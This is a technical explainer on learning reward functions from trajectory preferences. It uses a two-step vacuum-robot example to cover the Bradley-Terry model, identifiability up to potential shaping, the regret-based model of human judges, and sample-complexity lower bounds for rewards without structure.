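# Linear reward models in preference-based reinforcement learning: what can be identified, what can be learned, and which lower bounds are known

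## What does learning a reward from trajectory preferences involve?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from comparisons rather than scores. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program receives a number after each action and adjusts its behaviour to maximize the total. Somebody has to write the rule that produces those numbers, called the reward function. Instead of writing this function, the preference-based version uses a judge, usually a person, who looks at two recordings of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. From many such choices, an algorithm estimates a reward function that would explain them, then searches for behaviour that scores well on that estimate.

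Researchers developed these methods because reward functions are hard to write. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for removing all dirt but detects dirt only through a camera, so it can collect the reward by covering the dirt up. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, cite a medical study whose designers had to assign a number to a patient's death and chose −60. A doctor who could not defend that number could still say which of two courses of treatment went better. However, preferences carry less information than rewards. Anyone who has the rewards can work out the preferences, as Wang, Liu and Jin point out in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, but recovering rewards from preferences is uncertain, and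 most of the theory is about how uncertain it is.

### The decision process

The usual setting is a finite-horizon Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An episode lasts H steps, and H is called the horizon. A policy π gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H). The return r(τ) is the sum of the per-step rewards along the trajectory, and the value of a policy is its expected return.

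Suppose a vacuum robot takes two steps per evening, so H = 2. In the first step, it leaves its dock for either the hall or the living room. It always reaches the hall, but a thick rug lies in front of the living room, and the robot crosses it with probability 0.6 and gets stuck on it with probability 0.4. In the second step, it runs its brushes wherever it is. The owner cares about the living room twice as much as about the hall, so the true reward, which the robot never receives, is 2 for cleaning the living room, 1 for cleaning the hall and 0 for running the brushes on the rug. The first step has no reward. The three possible trajectories therefore have returns 2, 1 and 0. Going to the hall has value 1, and trying for the living room has value 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, so trying for the living room is optimal.

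The owner judges whole runs. She watches recordings of two evenings and says which she liked better, without explaining which moment decided it. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) also allows a score for the entire trajectory that need not split into per-step rewards. The best action can then depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode, which makes the set of policies to search much larger.

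### From returns to choices

Getting from the owner's answers back to returns takes an assumption about how a judge chooses. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model:

P(the judge prefers τ1 to τ0) = σ(r(τ1) − r(τ0)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A living-room run and a hall run differ in return by 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73, so the owner picks the living-room run about 73 times in 100. She picks the hall run the other 27 times, for reasons such as inattention or mood. A living-room run and a stuck run differ by 2, so she picks the living-room run with probability 0.88. If two runs have equal returns, she picks each with probability 0.5.

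The odds behind these probabilities multiply along a chain of comparisons. A difference of 1 means odds of e to 1, about 2.7 to 1. Multiplying the odds of living room over hall by the odds of hall over stuck gives about 7.4 to 1, the same odds the model assigns to living room over stuck. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the arguments for the model. One of the oldest derives the whole formula from this multiplication rule, given that each item has a single strength. The rival Thurstone–Mosteller model replaces σ with the normal cumulative distribution function, and the two models usually fit data about equally well.

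The BTL model makes fairly strong assumptions about people. It rules out a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, yet Wang and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky in which people did have such cyclic preferences. For judges of that kind, they instead look for a policy whose trajectories are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy. The model also implies that the probability of error approaches zero as the reward gap between two trajectories grows. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, doubted this and added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which keeps every preference probability between 0.05 and 0.95.

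With the model in place, estimation is a matter of maximum likelihood. Given N comparisons, one picks the reward function under which the judge's actual answers are most probable, that is, the r that maximises

Σₙ log σ(r(winnerₙ) − r(loserₙ)).

*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) divides the procedure into four steps: collecting pairs of trajectories, having people label which trajectory in each pair they prefer, fitting a reward to those labels, and running a reinforcement learning algorithm on the fitted reward as if it were the real one.

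### Three goals that come apart

Learning from trajectory preferences can have three different goals: recovering the reward function, predicting which of two trajectories the judge will prefer, and finding a policy with high value. Wirth and colleagues sort existing algorithms along similar lines, according to whether they learn a numeric utility function, a preference model or a policy directly. Success at one goal does not guarantee success at the others, as the vacuum robot example shows. The table gives the true returns and three wrong estimates of them.

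| Estimate | Stuck | Hall | Living room | Predicted chance that living room beats hall | Value of going to the hall | Value of trying the living room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True returns | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 added to every step's reward | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.73 | 3 | 3.2 |
| All rewards doubled | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.88 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Hall overrated | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Adding 1 to the reward at every step does not change any difference between returns. The predictions and the resulting policy are still perfect, but the reward is wrong, and no number of comparisons would reveal the error. Christiano and colleagues' data left this additive constant undetermined, so they shifted their reward estimates to have mean zero.

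Doubling the rewards also leads to the right policy, but it gives the wrong prediction that the owner prefers the living room 88 times in 100, when the true figure is 73. This error doesn't matter if the only goal is a working robot because, as Fürnkranz and colleagues observed early on, acting optimally does not require precise utilities. The scale of the reward is arbitrary in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it matters under the BTL model because a reward difference of 1 corresponds to specific odds.

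Overrating the hall is the harmful case. Suppose the owner always chose the run with the higher return. Returns of 0, 1.5 and 2 put the three runs in the correct order, so this estimate would predict all her answers. But a robot using it would go to the hall every evening, at a loss of 0.2 each time. Choosing the right policy requires knowing how much better the living room is, and her answers show only that it is better. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, a noiseless judge's answers may not determine the best policy. The same can happen with a noisy judge if σ is unknown, even when there are only two candidates for it.

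The judge's mistakes are useful because their frequency helps distinguish the true returns from the distorted ones. The BTL owner picks the living room over the hall with probability 0.73 under the true returns and 0.62 under the distorted ones. After a hundred comparisons of that pair, the standard error of the observed frequency is about 0.04, which is just about small enough to tell the two apart.

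Knowing the reward exactly is not enough to achieve the other two goals. If the robot's software has the correct returns of 0, 1 and 2 but puts the chance of crossing the rug at 0.4, it will calculate an expected return of 0.8 for the living room and choose the hall. A correct reward also gives correct predictions only if the judge follows the assumed model. If the judge answers at random one time in ten, the living room wins 71 times in 100 instead of the predicted 73, and the error grows to about 5 percentage points for trajectories whose returns are far apart.

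A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, possibly only up to a stated set of transformations, such as adding a constant. A problem is learnable if a policy within ε of the best can be found from a number of samples that grows only polynomially in the parameters of the problem. The robot's reward is not strictly identifiable, because it is determined only up to a constant, but this does not hinder learning. A problem can also be identifiable but not learnable. An example is a safe with H switches that opens for only one of the 2^H settings, with return 1 for opening it and 0 otherwise. Unlimited comparisons would identify the correct setting. But with 30 switches there are about a billion settings to try, and until one opens the safe, every comparison is between two failures that are equally likely to be preferred.

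### What the guarantees count

A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best achievable value. Going to the hall is 0.2-optimal for the robot, but not ε-optimal for any smaller ε. In a typical theorem, an algorithm returns an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ once it has enough data, and the amount of data it needs is its sample complexity. Sample complexity is the right measure when the policy is put to use after training.

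When the agent has to be useful while it is still learning, theorists measure regret, the total return lost over all episodes compared with always playing the best policy. Pacchiano and colleagues adapt this to comparisons. In each of T rounds, the learner picks two policies and a judge compares the two resulting trajectories. The loss for the round is the best policy's value minus the average value of the two chosen policies. A robot that tried the hall once and the living room once in every round would lose 0.1 per round, or 100 after a thousand rounds, and would never improve. If regret grows only like √T, the average loss per round shrinks like 1/√T and behaviour approaches the optimum. Pacchiano and colleagues also consider a second definition, based on how often the best policy would win a comparison against the ones the learner played. They show that the two definitions agree up to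 constant factors as long as all returns stay between −1 and 1.

"Samples" can mean trajectories, which take machine time, or human comparisons, which take a person's attention. Wang and colleagues use "sample complexity" for the number of interactions with the environment and "query complexity" for the number of calls to the judge; Zhan and colleagues write N_tra and N_hum. One bound may look better than another only because it counts the samples that are easier to collect. The robot can learn how often it gets stuck on the rug by driving all night unattended, but the 0.73 has to come from the owner. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, took 3 to 5 seconds over an average query, and spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on a task. For rewards with a linear structure, Zhan and colleagues give an algorithm that needs a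 number of human comparisons that does not depend on the number of states or actions, even where the number of trajectories does.

### Origins

The comparison model is much older than reinforcement learning. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 for rating chess players, Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, and R. Duncan Luce's name was added because of his 1959 axiom of choice. Preferences entered reinforcement learning around 2011, when *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, by Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, presented a first step towards combining preference learning with reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues describe other early work as dealing with small problems and assuming that rewards were linear in hand-coded features. In 2017, they scaled up the approach by replacing those features with neural networks fitted to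 comparisons of clips one to two seconds long, and they taught agents to play Atari games and a simulated robot to do a backflip. The same comparison model is now also used to train language models, where people compare two pieces of text. Hamilton and colleagues list this among its applications, along with wine tasting and journal citations.

Theory came later, and in 2021 Pacchiano and colleagues still described guarantees as sparse. Their own analysis assumed that a trajectory's score is linear in known features. Chen, Zhong and colleagues extended the regret analysis to general function classes in *Human-in-the-loop* (2022). The linear model is the standard starting point because a learner needs some structure to generalize from comparisons of a few trajectories to the rest, and linearity reduces the unknown reward to a short list of numbers that logistic regression can estimate. The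 model is also less restrictive than it may seem, since a separate reward for every state and action is itself a linear model with one feature for each pair.

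## Which rewards can preferences tell apart, even with unlimited data?

Suppose the vacuum robot's owner answers every possible question infinitely often. For each pair of runs, the learner then knows the exact probability p with which she prefers τ1 to τ0. The BTL model sets p = σ(r(τ1) − r(τ0)), and solving for the difference gives

r(τ1) − r(τ0) = log(p / (1 − p)).

She prefers the living room to the hall 73% of the time and to a stuck run 88% of the time, so the learner can infer that the living room's return is higher by 1 and 2, respectively. By comparing every run with one reference run, the learner recovers all returns up to a shared constant. It cannot determine that constant, because rewards with the same differences in return produce the same preference probabilities.

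### Moving reward between steps

We can build such a pair by adding a constant to every step's reward, or by moving reward from one step to another. For the second method, we choose a number Φ for each place the robot can reach in its first step, add Φ to the reward for arriving there, and subtract it from the reward for running the brushes there. With Φ = 5 for the hall, −1 for the living room and 0 for the rug, the rewards change as follows.

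| Run | True first reward | True second reward | Return | Altered first reward | Altered second reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Living room | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

Every return stays the same, so every preference probability does too. Yet the altered version gives the robot a reward of 5 for entering the hall and a penalty of 4 for cleaning there. Someone who used these numbers to infer what the owner wants would conclude that she dislikes a clean hall.

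This alteration is an instance of potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. A potential function Φ assigns a number to every state, and the shaped reward for moving from s to s′ with action a is

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential of a state is added to the reward when the agent enters that state and subtracted when the agent leaves it. Along a trajectory, these terms cancel except for the potentials of the first and last states. If the potential is zero once the episode is over, the return changes by −Φ(s₁), which is the same for all trajectories that begin in the same state. In a finite-horizon problem, Φ may also depend on the step. Adding a constant to every reward is then a special case, since a potential equal to minus the number of steps left adds 1 to each reward.

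Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that there is no other ambiguity among the transitions the agent can reach. Suppose the returns of two rewards r and r′ differ by the same constant on every complete trajectory. All trajectories that follow the same path to a state s share the same beginning, so the returns of r and r′ from s onward must differ by the same amount on every continuation. That amount depends only on s and serves as the potential Φ(s). Comparing the difference at s with the difference at the next state s′ gives the shaping formula.

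The robot example is consistent with this. It has six rewards, two for each run, and the owner's answers determine two independent differences. The remaining four numbers are the potentials of the dock, the hall, the living room and the rug.

Many analyses let the reward depend only on the state and action, which removes some of this freedom. A living-room run and a stuck run both begin with the action of trying for the living room, so their first rewards must be equal, and so must the potentials of the living room and the rug. Skalse and colleagues note that this restriction removes nothing in a deterministic environment, because the state and action already determine the next state. When the reward is linear in known features, the changes to θ that preferences cannot reveal are those orthogonal to every feature difference.

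### Complete trajectories and fragments

The theorems of Skalse and colleagues cover environments with finitely many states and actions, where an episode may go on forever. Rewards may depend on the next state, s′. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so the shaping term becomes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A transition is possible if the environment can produce it, and reachable if it lies on a possible trajectory from some start state. The judge compares either complete trajectories from a start state or fragments, which are finite stretches of any length that can begin anywhere. The table lists the changes to the reward that each kind of comparison cannot detect.

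| | Noisy judge (BTL, known noise level) | Noiseless judge |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trajectories | Exactly: potential shaping with the same potential at every start state, and any change to unreachable transitions | At least: the changes in the column to the left, and multiplying all rewards by a positive constant |
| Fragments | Exactly: any change to impossible transitions | At least: multiplying by a positive constant, and any change to impossible transitions. At most: any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero, and any change to impossible transitions |

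The potential must have the same value at every start state only because the judge compares trajectories with different start states. If she always compares two trajectories with the same start state, the potential can differ from one start state to another.

The result for noisy fragments looks surprisingly strong because it removes even the ambiguity of an additive constant. The proof compares a single transition with a fragment of length zero, which has return 0. The transition is preferred with probability σ(r(s, a, s′)), so inverting σ gives its reward. In practice, this means asking the owner whether a clip is better than no clip. If she only compares clips of equal length, as in most experiments, a constant added to the reward at every step cancels, so her preferences cannot determine it. Skalse and colleagues leave open how much remains undetermined when fragments have a minimum and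 maximum length. A separate problem arises when the judge sees only part of each trajectory.

With noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments, which rewards can be told apart depends on the environment. One of their two extreme examples has a single state and two actions, with rewards 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the second action once is worth exactly as much as taking the first one twice, and this tie fixes the ratio between the two rewards, leaving only their scale undetermined. In the other example, one transition has a positive reward and everything after it has zero reward, so any positive number in its place would rank the fragments the same way. For noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories, they prove only that the listed changes cannot be detected, and they note that some environments have other undetectable changes.

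### What the judge's mistakes add

The noisy judge is more informative than one who never errs, because the latter reveals only the order of the returns. Suppose three trajectories have returns of either 0, 1 and 10 or 0, 9 and 10. A judge who never errs ranks them the same way in both cases, but that ranking doesn't determine whether the agent should choose the middle trajectory for certain or an even chance of either of the others. The gamble has an expected return of 5, so the agent should take it if the middle trajectory returns 1 and decline it if the middle trajectory returns 9.

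With a BTL judge, it is easy to tell returns of 0, 1 and 10 from returns of 0, 9 and 10. In the first case, she prefers the middle trajectory to the worst 73% of the time, and the best to the middle in all but about one comparison in 8,100. In the second case, the two frequencies are swapped.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar gamble to prove that noiseless comparisons can leave the optimal policy undetermined. The paper connects this result to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theory. A ranking of outcomes gives only an ordinal utility, but decisions under risk need a cardinal one, in which the sizes of the gaps between utilities have meaning. Von Neumann and Morgenstern obtained cardinal utilities by asking for preferences between lotteries.

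Lottery comparisons could also be used here. Skalse and colleagues show that a judge's noiseless comparisons of lotteries over complete trajectories determine the reward up to potential shaping, positive scaling and changes to unreachable transitions. We could ask the owner whether she would rather have a robot that always cleans the hall or one that reaches the living room six times in ten and otherwise gets stuck. Her answer to this one question would be enough to choose between the two policies, without measuring error rates.

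Orderings can mislead even in a deterministic environment, as in a second counterexample from Knox and colleagues. In a simple version, a direct exit has reward −10 and a detour has two steps with reward −4 each, so the detour is better, at −8 against −10. A noiseless judge who sees one step at a time prefers either detour step to the direct exit. She would have the same preferences if each detour step had reward −6, although the detour would then total −12 and the direct exit would be better.

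In this example, noise in the comparisons of single steps lets the learner work out that a detour step is 6 better than the exit. But the learner still cannot tell rewards of −4 and −10 from rewards of −7 and −13, and in the second case the direct exit is better, with a total of −13 against −14. Adding the same constant to every step's reward can change which route is better because the routes have different lengths. A judge who compared both routes from start to finish would reveal which is better, even without noise.

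This problem affects practical work with clips. Suppose a task gives a reward of -1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. A learned reward that is too high by 2 everywhere gives +1 per step, so the best policy is to stay away from the goal. Knox and colleagues report that return-based learning performed catastrophically in grid worlds where episodes could end early, unless they added a correction. They suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often give all episodes the same length, which makes the added constant harmless.

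### How far to trust the noise

The cardinal information comes from a specific assumption about how errors depend on the reward gap, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise would not provide it. For example, if a judge picks the wrong option one time in ten regardless of the gap, we can learn only the order of the rewards from their choices.

Even if errors have the logistic form, their overall rate may be unknown. The model then has an extra parameter β > 0:

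P(the judge prefers τ1 to τ0) = σ(β(r(τ1) − r(τ0))).

A larger β describes a more careful judge. The log-odds of a preference equal β times the difference in returns, so a judge with β = 1 and returns 0, 1 and 2 gives each answer with the same probability as one with β = 2 and returns 0, 0.5 and 1. The standard BTL formula sets β = 1, which is a choice of units, and Knox and colleagues note that scaling the reward has the same effect as changing the noise level. Comparisons therefore determine the scale of the reward only if we know β from another source.

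An unknown scale leaves the best policy unchanged, as the doubled rewards did, but it matters when the learned reward is weighed against something in fixed units. Suppose trying for the living room drains the battery, which carries a penalty of 0.15 on the owner's true scale. Trying is still better than going to the hall, with a return of 1.05 against 1. But a learner that wrongly assumes β = 2 halves the learned returns and not the penalty, so it computes 0.45 for trying and 0.5 for the hall, and sends the robot to the hall.

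The problem is more serious if the noise level varies from pair to pair. With returns of 0, 1 and 10 again, suppose the judge has β = 9 when she compares the two lower trajectories, β = 1/9 for the two upper ones, and β = 1 for the outer pair. Her log-odds are then 9, 1 and 10, exactly those of a judge with constant β = 1 and returns 0, 9 and 10. People could plausibly behave a little like this, since some pairs of recordings are harder to compare than others. The learner would then mistake the difficulty of a comparison for a small difference in value.

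### When the ambiguity is harmless

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues give a test: data are sufficient for a purpose if all rewards that would produce the same data also lead to the same result for that purpose. By this test, noisy comparisons are sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the environment where the judge made her comparisons. Potential shaping subtracts the average potential of the start state from the value of every policy, so it preserves the whole ranking of policies. The robot with rewards of 5 and −4 for the hall would still try to reach the living room. Rewards for unreachable transitions make no difference because the agent never makes those transitions. Noiseless comparisons are insufficient in some environments, for the reasons given above.

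The ambiguity is severe when the rewards are used to assign credit to individual steps, because the altered rewards give a completely wrong account of which step the owner values. They also fail if the agent weighs the steps differently from the judge. For example, if second-step rewards count only half, the true rewards make trying for the living room worth 0.6 and going to the hall worth 0.5. The altered rewards make them worth 0.3 and 3, so the agent would prefer the hall. The same thing can happen if episodes become shorter, because the robot may then receive the added reward without reaching the later step that subtracts it.

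A reward learned from noisy comparisons can still give the right optimal policies when transition probabilities change. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. If the rug becomes thicker and the robot crosses it with probability 0.4, the altered rewards give 0.8 for the living room and 1 for the hall, just as the true ones do. This guarantee does not cover new environments with transitions that were unreachable before, such as those through a newly opened kitchen door. The data do not constrain the reward for those transitions, so the robot's behavior will depend on how its software extrapolates.

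Skalse and colleagues also prove a much more pessimistic theorem about transfer, for data that cannot detect a shift of reward between the possible outcomes of one action when the average stays the same. Suppose we take 2 away from the robot's reward for reaching the living room and add 3 for getting stuck. With a crossing probability of 0.6, the average change is −1.2 + 1.2 = 0, so trying for the living room has the same value as before. In a new environment where the probability is 0.4, the average change is +1. Trying then appears to be worth 1.8, and the robot prefers it even though the hall is actually better. In general, such a shift can give the action any expected reward in the new environment. Comparisons of complete trajectories can detect the shift, because it implies that the owner prefers a stuck run to a living-room run, and her answers rule that out. The problem also disappears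 if the reward depends only on state and action.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much harm an ambiguity in the reward can do, which a yes-or-no test of identifiability leaves out. They collect all rewards consistent with the data into a feasible set. For planning, a policy's loss under a given reward is how much worse it performs than the best policy, possibly under changed transition probabilities. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the policy whose largest loss over the set is smallest, and they call that smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for that purpose.

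In the robot example, suppose the learner knows that a stuck run has return 0 and a living-room run has return 2, and a noiseless owner has told it only that the hall is somewhere in between. Always going to the hall could lose 1.2 if the hall is worth almost nothing, while always trying for the living room could lose 0.8 if the hall is worth almost 2. The safest policy goes to the hall with probability 0.4 and can lose at most 0.48. If the robot crosses the rug 95% of the time, the same answers leave a worst-case loss of less than 0.1, because trying for the living room is then a good choice for nearly every possible value of the hall. A BTL owner's answers would reveal that the hall is worth 1, which would bring the loss to zero in both cases.

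In Lazzati and Metelli's experiment, a simulated person, Alice, assigns values to three kinds of object on a three-lane road. The learner must estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, given one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three noiseless comparisons of trajectories. The true difference in return is 0.39, but the feedback is compatible with any value from −0.62 to 1.02, so it does not show which policy she prefers. Their method estimates the difference as the midpoint, 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward from the feasible set could be wrong by twice as much. The problem is tiny and they gave the algorithm the exact transition probabilities, so the experiment is more an illustration of the method than a test of it.

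### Learning from demonstrations instead

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from an expert's actions instead of from stated preferences. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study experts who choose better actions more often but never rule any out, much as the BTL judge does with trajectories. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The expert's action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so they supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one free number per state. Cao and colleagues show that these free numbers can be any value function, meaning the return the expert expects from each state onwards. The data don't separate immediate reward from expected future reward, and the resulting freedom has nearly the same form as potential shaping.

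They also show that if two experts have the same reward but different discount rates, or act in sufficiently different environments, their combined behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express "sufficiently different" as a matrix rank condition that can be checked by computer, and extend it to rewards that are linear in known features. In their analysis, some rewards cannot be identified from any number of experts. For example, if the weather affects the reward but no action affects the weather, behaviour cannot show how much the expert likes sunshine. Trajectory comparisons can reveal this preference, since a judge may be shown a sunny run and a rainy one.

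Learning a reward from demonstrations also requires assumptions about the expert, just as learning one from comparisons requires assumptions about the judge. Skalse and Abate (2025) find in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that when experts discount the future non-exponentially, as people seem to, their behaviour may not even determine the right optimal policy.

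### Judges who look ahead

Short clips can expose a potential, but they solve the problem of per-step credit only if the owner judges each clip by the reward inside it and ignores where it leads. For example, she might see only the first step of two runs, one ending in the hall and the other in the living room. The true reward for both steps is 0, so she should have no preference, while under the altered rewards she should choose the hall more than 99% of the time. But a real owner would probably choose the living room, because she knows what comes next.

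Knox and colleagues doubt that people do this. One of their examples has two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall but has not hit it yet. In the second, it escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The scrape costs some reward, so a return-based judge prefers the first clip. The alternative they propose is that people judge clips by regret, in a sense that is separate from the regret of a learning algorithm. Let V\*(s) be the best expected return obtainable from state s, and Q\*(s, a) the best obtainable after taking action a there. The regret of a clip is the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over its steps, that is, how much the agent gave away by acting suboptimally. The judge then follows a logistic model with the lower-regret clip as the likely winner:

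P(the judge prefers clip 1 to clip 0) = σ(regret of clip 0 − regret of clip 1).

The regret-based and return-based models agree on complete trajectories that start in the same state if transitions are deterministic, but they can differ sharply if transitions are random. Trying for the living room is the robot's optimal action, with value 1.2, so it has regret 0 whether or not the robot gets stuck. Going to the hall has regret 0.2. A regret-based owner would therefore prefer a stuck run to a hall run 55% of the time, compared with 27% for a return-based owner, because the regret-based owner recognizes that the robot made the right decision and was unlucky.

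Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, any reward that fits the data perfectly has the same optimal policies as the true one. The proof does not require noisy answers. Clips containing only optimal actions have regret 0 and all others have more, so the optimal actions can be read from the top-ranked clips. The result holds for episodes of varying length and for an unknown discount rate, where equal-length comparisons based on return can fail. Its weakness is that the judge has to recognize optimal behaviour when she sees it. It also does not guarantee that the reward itself can be recovered. A noiseless regret-based owner would give the same answers for any value of the hall below 1.2, so the robot could not learn from them what to do once the rug became thicker.

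Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by having Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compare clips of a delivery vehicle in a grid world. The vehicle gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with small penalties for each move. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better and led to policies closer to the intended goal. This supports the idea that people consider where a clip leads, but because the vehicle's moves involved no chance, the experiment does not show whether people excuse bad luck.

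If people do judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by return, it will mistake the optimal advantage, which is the negated regret of each step, for a reward. A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines this error. The error can be harmless if the environment stays the same and episodes have a fixed length. The optimal advantage is 0 for optimal actions and negative for all others, so maximizing it leads to the right policy. If the transition probabilities change, the learned policy can be wrong. The robot would have learned a reward of 0 for trying the living room and −0.2 for going to the hall. If the chance of crossing the rug then fell to 0.4, it would keep trying for the living room and lose 0.2 each evening, whereas a robot that had learned the returns would switch to the hall.

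The return-based model is still widely used despite its poorer fit to human choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) attributes its appeal to its simplicity and the amount of research that already builds on it. Fitting the regret model directly requires the optimal values under each candidate reward, so the learner must solve a new planning problem whenever the estimate changes. With the return-based model, the learner can fit the reward first and plan afterwards.

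## Why does learning fail when the reward has no structure?

Unlimited comparisons determine every difference in return, but a real learner can make only finitely many. The example of the safe with H switches showed that a reward can be identifiable and still take too many comparisons to find in practice. The same difficulty arises whenever there are many trajectories and knowing the return of one gives no information about the returns of the others.

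### One good trajectory among many

Suppose a learner takes one of A actions at each of H steps, and every sequence of actions leads to a different state. The possible trajectories form a tree with A^H leaves. One trajectory, τ\*, has return 1, and all the others have return 0. The learner already knows the transitions and can ask the judge to compare any two trajectories.

If a pair does not include τ\*, both returns are 0 and a BTL judge prefers each trajectory with probability 1/2. Suppose τ\* is chosen uniformly at random and a fair coin replaces the judge. The learner's questions then cannot depend on τ\*. After N comparisons it has seen at most 2N trajectories, so the chance that τ\* was among them is at most 2N/A^H. The real judge's answers follow the same distribution as the coin's until a pair includes τ\*, so the same bound holds with the real judge.

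The learner must finally output a policy, whose value is the probability that it follows τ\*. A policy with value above 1/2 therefore amounts to a guess of τ\*, which adds one trajectory to the 2N already compared. The chance of success is then at most (2N + 1)/A^H, so raising it to 1/2 takes about A^H/4 comparisons.

With A = 2 and H = 20, there are 1,048,576 trajectories and the learner needs at least 262,144 comparisons. At four seconds per answer, roughly the pace of Christiano and colleagues' raters, these would take 12 days without a break, and the comparisons needed for H = 30 would take 34 years.

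Learning fails because the learner has to find τ\* by trial, not because the judge makes mistakes. If τ\* had return 10, the judge would almost never misjudge a comparison that included it, but the learner would still have to come across it first. An exact score for each trajectory would hardly help, because the learner would see 0 every time until it tried τ\*. Even a reward after every action would make no difference if the only nonzero reward came with the last action of τ\*.

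### What additivity buys

Suppose now that the state is just the step number, so that an action earns a reward and has no other effect. With two actions and 20 steps, there are still 1,048,576 trajectories, but 2 × 20 = 40 rewards determine all their returns. Comparisons have to determine only the 20 differences in reward between the two actions, one for each step.

With additive rewards, τ\* cannot be the only trajectory with return 1 while all others have return 0. If two trajectories swap their second halves, the two sums still contain the same 40 rewards, so the total of the two returns stays the same. But if τ\* were the only good trajectory, swapping its second half with that of a completely different trajectory would change the total from 1 to 0. Under additivity, at least one of the two new trajectories must therefore have a positive return, which the learner can detect.

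Suppose the right action at each of 20 steps is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The learner can take any trajectory, change the action at a single step and ask which version is better. The version with the right action is preferred 73% of the time. The learner can ask 57 times about each step, for a total of 1,140 comparisons, and choose the action that is preferred more often. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, it then gets all 20 steps right with probability at least 95%.

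This count slightly overstates the benefit of additivity, because the best trajectory now has return 20 rather than 1. If the 20 right actions together are worth 1, each is worth 0.05 and the better version is preferred only 51.2% of the time. The same procedure then needs about 384,000 comparisons, more than the blind search's minimum of 262,144. The advantage of additivity appears as the number of steps grows. With 40 steps, the procedure needs about 3.4 million comparisons and the blind search at least 275 billion.

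### When the state records the whole history

Additivity helps when many trajectories share the same few rewards, and whether they do depends on what the state contains. When a program writes text, the state is usually the text so far and the action is the next word. Each complete text of a given length then has its own final state-action pair, so any score for complete texts can be written as a sum of per-step rewards, with the whole score on the last word and 0 on all earlier words. The reward for τ\* alone is additive too, with a reward of 1 for the right last action after exactly the right 19 others. Each trajectory again has its own parameter, and assuming additivity does not rule out any reward function.

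How quickly the sharing disappears depends on how many past actions the state records.

| What the state records, besides the step number | Number of rewards (A = 2, H = 20) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 |
| The last action | 78 |
| The last 4 actions | 542 |
| The last 9 actions | 12,286 |
| All previous actions | 2,097,150 |

A reward for τ\* alone has to depend on all 20 actions at once, so only the last row can represent it. That row has about twice as many reward values as there are trajectories. The surplus consists of potentials, which comparisons of complete trajectories cannot detect.

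A short memory also limits which preferences a reward model can represent. Suppose the return of a two-word menu item is the sum of a reward for its first word and a reward for its second. The returns of "hot soup" and "cold beer" then have the same total as those of "cold soup" and "hot beer", so the model cannot rank both sensible items above both of the others. A state that records the previous word solves the problem but requires a separate reward for every pair of words.

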